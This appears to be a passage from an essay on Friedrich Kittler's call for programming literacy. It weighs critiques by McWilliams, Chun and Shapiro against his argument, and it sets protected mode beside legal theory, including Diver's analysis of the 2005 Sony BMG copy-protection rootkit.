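Kittler's routine for the Euler–Mascheroni constant shows what he meant by literacy. As n grows, the difference between the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n and the natural logarithm of n shrinks towards this constant, which is about 0.577. For n = 10 the difference is about 0.626. A mathematician can write this basic definition in one line. In Kittler's 1998 file, the formula is in a comment, which has no effect on the program. Below it are 56 lines of commands that load, add and move numbers among the eight registers of the processor's floating-point unit, the part that handles fractions. In an earlier version, he used C only to ask the user for the number of iterations and to print the result.

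Someone who works through the 56 lines learns things that the formula leaves out. The formula uses numbers with endlessly many digits, but a register holds only a fixed number of digits, so the result depends slightly on how the program rounds. But the commands don't explain why the difference settles near 0.577, and a reader could follow every one of them correctly without knowing what the program was for.

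Kittler's remedy is also dated, because hardware now performs more of the procedures that programmers once wrote themselves. He spent years on ray tracing, a way of computing a picture by following beams of light, and many graphics chips now have circuits for it. He called such procedures *versenkt*, "sunk" into the hardware, where they run faster. A programmer can start the circuit and collect the picture, but can't step through the calculation as Kittler did in his debugger. Assembly code written for one family of processors also won't run on another. Few people would now recommend assembly language as a general education in computing.

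A defender of Kittler could answer that a student who has written a ray tracer will understand what the circuit does, even without being able to open it. That seems right, but then his classes teach principles, which students could also learn by using a higher-level language.

### Programmers and their layers

Most of Kittler's critics address "There Is No Software" rather than "Protected Mode", so they say more about whether software conceals the machine than about the processor's checks.

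McWilliams, in *The Other Software*, objects that Kittler leaves out the programmer, and so can only interpret the layers between WordPerfect and the circuits as an attempt to hide the machine for the sake of intellectual property. A longer version of the argument, in Aceti and Penny's *DAC09* (2012), starts from the variety of programming languages. Two programmers can write the same software in different languages, and their versions will produce different voltages. Programmers usually choose a language that suits their skills and way of thinking about the problem. If the voltages vary while the task stays the same, it is hard to tell from them what the programmers were writing.

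McWilliams adds that programmers also run code in their heads, slowly and imperfectly, because otherwise they could not know what a line will do. Since nobody can hold a whole system in mind, programmers divide it into parts and trust each part to work while they think about another. A driver likewise uses the pedals without thinking about the engine. On this account, layers exist largely because people need them in order to think. Kittler's own file supports the point, since only a human reader could use the formula in the comment.

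The essay's other objection is political. If programs are nothing but voltages, then a virus that destroys a country's economy does the same thing as a game of Minesweeper, and nobody can say anything about the politics of either. This objection damages Kittler's argument because he plainly wanted to talk about politics.

But McWilliams also concedes that useful abstractions can "effectively put the user at the mercy of the designers". The essay compares software sold without its source code to new cars that owners can no longer repair at home. A defender of Kittler could reply that drivers who don't think about the engine can still lift the bonnet, whereas protected mode can shut out even an expert. McWilliams's account of why programmers want layers does not explain why anyone should lock them. Engineers lock them for reasons that have little to do with making code easier to think about.

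### Seeing code and knowing what it does

Wendy Chun is closer to Kittler. In *On Software, or the Persistence of Visual Knowledge* (2004), she cites "There Is No Software" and accepts that programming languages hide the machine. But she doubts the remedy, because she thinks seeing code no longer guarantees knowing what a computer does, if it ever did.

One reason is that a program, which is a file on a disk, differs from a process, which is what happens when the computer runs that file. "Microsoft Word" is the name of both. The process depends on the user's data, the other programs running and messages from elsewhere, so a person could read the whole file and still be surprised. Chun gives the example of Microsoft's Media Player, which at the time sent the company information about the CDs that people played. Its licence also let Microsoft change parts of the operating system without notice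 in the name of security, which Chun says meant security from the user.

Chun also distrusts the feeling of mastery that programming gives. A beginner's first program usually prints "Hello World", and the pleasure lies in giving a command and seeing its effect. But the programming language makes the link between the two clear by hiding nearly everything in between. The argument also applies to the debugger Kittler loved, although Chun doesn't discuss it. A debugger is itself a program that pauses another program and prints the contents of the registers as text, so Kittler was looking at a display that other programmers had designed.

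Chun's history of early programming suggests that knowing the hardware does not necessarily bring power. The ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, at first had no software in the modern sense. Its operators, women hired as "subprofessionals", programmed it by plugging in cables and setting switches. They knew the machine well enough to tell a programming error from a faulty vacuum tube, yet some had to gain further qualifications to keep their jobs. Public Seminar's *Wendy Chun on Software and the Machine* (2015) adds that it is often unclear whether programmers in general make the rules or merely follow them.

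John Backus, who developed the language Fortran, said that by the 1950s many programmers had come to see themselves as a "priesthood" guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary people. Fortran let scientists write programs without them. Chun is wary of calling this a liberation, because the new languages also reduced programmers' power over their machines, but she does not want to go back. She quotes Harry Reed, an ENIAC programmer, who recalled that "one was supposed to suffer to do it". Kittler's small circle of assembly programmers had a somewhat similar attitude.

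Kittler could have granted most of this and still defended his classes, because even incomplete knowledge of the machine is enough to catch some lies about what it does. For example, someone who wants to know whether a media player reports on its users has to examine the data it sends or the instructions it contains. They can't tell from the screen, and they may not be able to rely on the company's assurances.

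### How much the bottom layer decides

Shapiro, in *From Sociology to Media Studies to Software Studies, part two*, rejects Kittler's view of the hardware itself. Shapiro takes Kittler to argue in "There Is No Software" that the binary logic of the processor spreads upwards into every language, interface and cultural pattern, but holds that the layers above the kernel "can indeed be anything". Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann used computers to run algorithms on data, which Shapiro calls a cultural decision influenced by the military needs of their time. Other people could treat code as a form of creative writing, as some artists who write programs live in front of an audience already do.

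Shapiro is right that binary circuits determine very little about the meaning of what runs on them. The same processor can calculate a payroll or generate poems. But saying it can run "anything" is too strong, since a program also needs time, memory and the kernel's permission to use devices. Kittler could have pointed out that "Protected Mode" is about permission, which Shapiro's argument doesn't address.

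Shapiro also writes that for Kittler computing will forever be Turing's universal machine, which is not quite fair. "There Is No Software" ends by calling for machines that nobody could program in the usual sense. Kittler took the idea from the scientist Michael Conrad, who argued that engineers have to restrict the interactions among a computer's parts to make it programmable, which reduces how much information it can process. Kittler later saw quantum computing as a sign that Turing was not "the technical end of history".

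These hopes are hard to reconcile with his wish for literacy. McWilliams describes an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip whose wiring can be reconfigured. Thompson's system tried many configurations, combined the most successful ones and repeated the process until one could tell two audible tones apart. The winning circuit exploited irregularities in the material of that particular chip. It had far fewer layers between the task and the silicon than any of Kittler's programs, but it had no list of instructions for anyone to read.

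The reviewer in Mediamatic, discussing "Protected Mode", fears that Kittler's approach ends in "a technological variant of economic determinism". Economic determinists hold that the economy determines the rest of society, and Kittler seems to give technical media that role. In *The Force of Code* (2009), Karavas retells a story in which the sociologist Niklas Luhmann makes a gentler version of this complaint to Kittler in a taxi. When a messenger rides through the gate, Luhmann told him, people like you ask about the horse and people like me ask about the message. The Mediamatic reviewer also thinks Kittler has no explanation for the power of images, or for why people are so content to stay on the surface of the screen.

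The same review makes the more practical objection that people who know the core of the machine may be right, but can only watch with everyone else as the software industry grows. This is hard for Kittler to answer because the review accepts that the experts have this knowledge and denies only that it gives them influence.

Kittler ran programming classes and praised Torvalds, which a strict determinist would have had little reason to do. He evidently thought that people who understood the machine could change their situation. Torvalds did so, but he also needed other programmers to join him and a licence that kept their work open, which a course in assembly language doesn't provide.

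### Rules in the chip and rules in law

In "Protected Mode" Kittler proposed that scholars stop treating power as a function of society and try to construct sociology "from the chip's architectures". Two writers close to him attempted something similar for law: Markus Krajewski, who had belonged to his programming circle, and the legal historian Cornelia Vismann (1961–2010), who wrote a book on ancient Greece with him. Minkkinen (2023) explains in *Media, Cultural Techniques, and the Law* that Vismann studied law through its equipment. For example, a courtroom table largely determines who sits where and who may speak, even though no statute regulates the table.

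In *Computer Juridisms*, Vismann and Krajewski (2008) argue that the basic operation of both a legal system and a computer is to grant or refuse access. Just as a state gives rights to persons, the 80286 gives rights to programs through its four privilege levels, and they conclude that "the chip is sovereign". They find a similar order in Unix, which divides scarce processor time among its users and places an administrator, root, above them. Most programmers, too, work within limits that other programmers have set.

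Vismann and Krajewski therefore see law and computers as competing over what people can do. A statute takes effect only after somebody has interpreted and applied it, whereas a rule in code takes effect when the program runs. They describe lawmakers trying to keep up by treating digital objects like physical things and by creating artificial scarcity, so that a file anyone could copy endlessly counts as a single piece of property. Lawmakers also rely on electronic authentication to connect a machine's address with a person.

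The comparison explains well how a technical arrangement can work like a body of rules that no legislature passed. It is less clear about who rules, because it presents the chip, the administrator and the programmer all as authorities. An administrator can change a user's permissions in a minute, but a chip cannot decide to change its own rules. Vismann and Krajewski also oversimplify the history when they say that legislators ignored computers until 1989 because the machines already had a legal order of their own. The antitrust case against IBM had begun twenty years earlier.

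The legal scholar Laurence Diver took up their work and reached a more definite conclusion. He proposed that lawyers regard the law as another user of the machine. A person can do with a computer only what its design allows, and the same limit applies to a legislature that wants a computer to carry out a rule. Power therefore lies mainly with the designers, and Diver (2021) asks in *Digisprudence* what would make their use of it legitimate.

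His main example is the copy protection that the record company Sony BMG put on music CDs in 2005. When a customer put such a disc in a PC, it installed software that limited copying and playback, even if the customer refused the licence. Anyone who knew how to switch off Windows' automatic start for discs could avoid the software and copy the music freely. The case supports Kittler's plea for literacy unusually well, because the design failed to enforce copyright against the people most likely to infringe it, while it restricted honest customers who knew less about their computers and exposed them to security risks.

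One version of the software altered the Windows kernel to hide its own files. Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, discovered this by examining his own PC with low-level tools, much as Kittler would have wished. He could expose the scheme, but his knowledge alone could not repair other people's machines. By Diver's figures, the software affected up to two million users, and the scandal led to the recall of about 7.3 million CDs. The company's first removal tools created serious security problems of their own.

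Diver therefore wants to set standards for code before companies release it. People should be able to find out where a program comes from and what it does, choose how it affects them, react before it acts, and contest the result. Outside bodies should be able to inspect it. He wants the standards applied this early because, although a court can set aside an invalid contract, badly designed code runs as soon as it ships, lawful or not, and its users may never notice the fault.

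Protected mode would only partly meet these standards. Intel published the rules, so anyone can learn how the processor checks programs. But someone whose program fails a check can contest the outcome only with whoever controls the kernel, and if the kernel is closed, outsiders will struggle to find out why its limits are where they are. Diver's approach would also still require some of Kittler's literacy, because an outside body can inspect a kernel only if it employs people who can read one, though inspectors would need that literacy more than PC owners in general.
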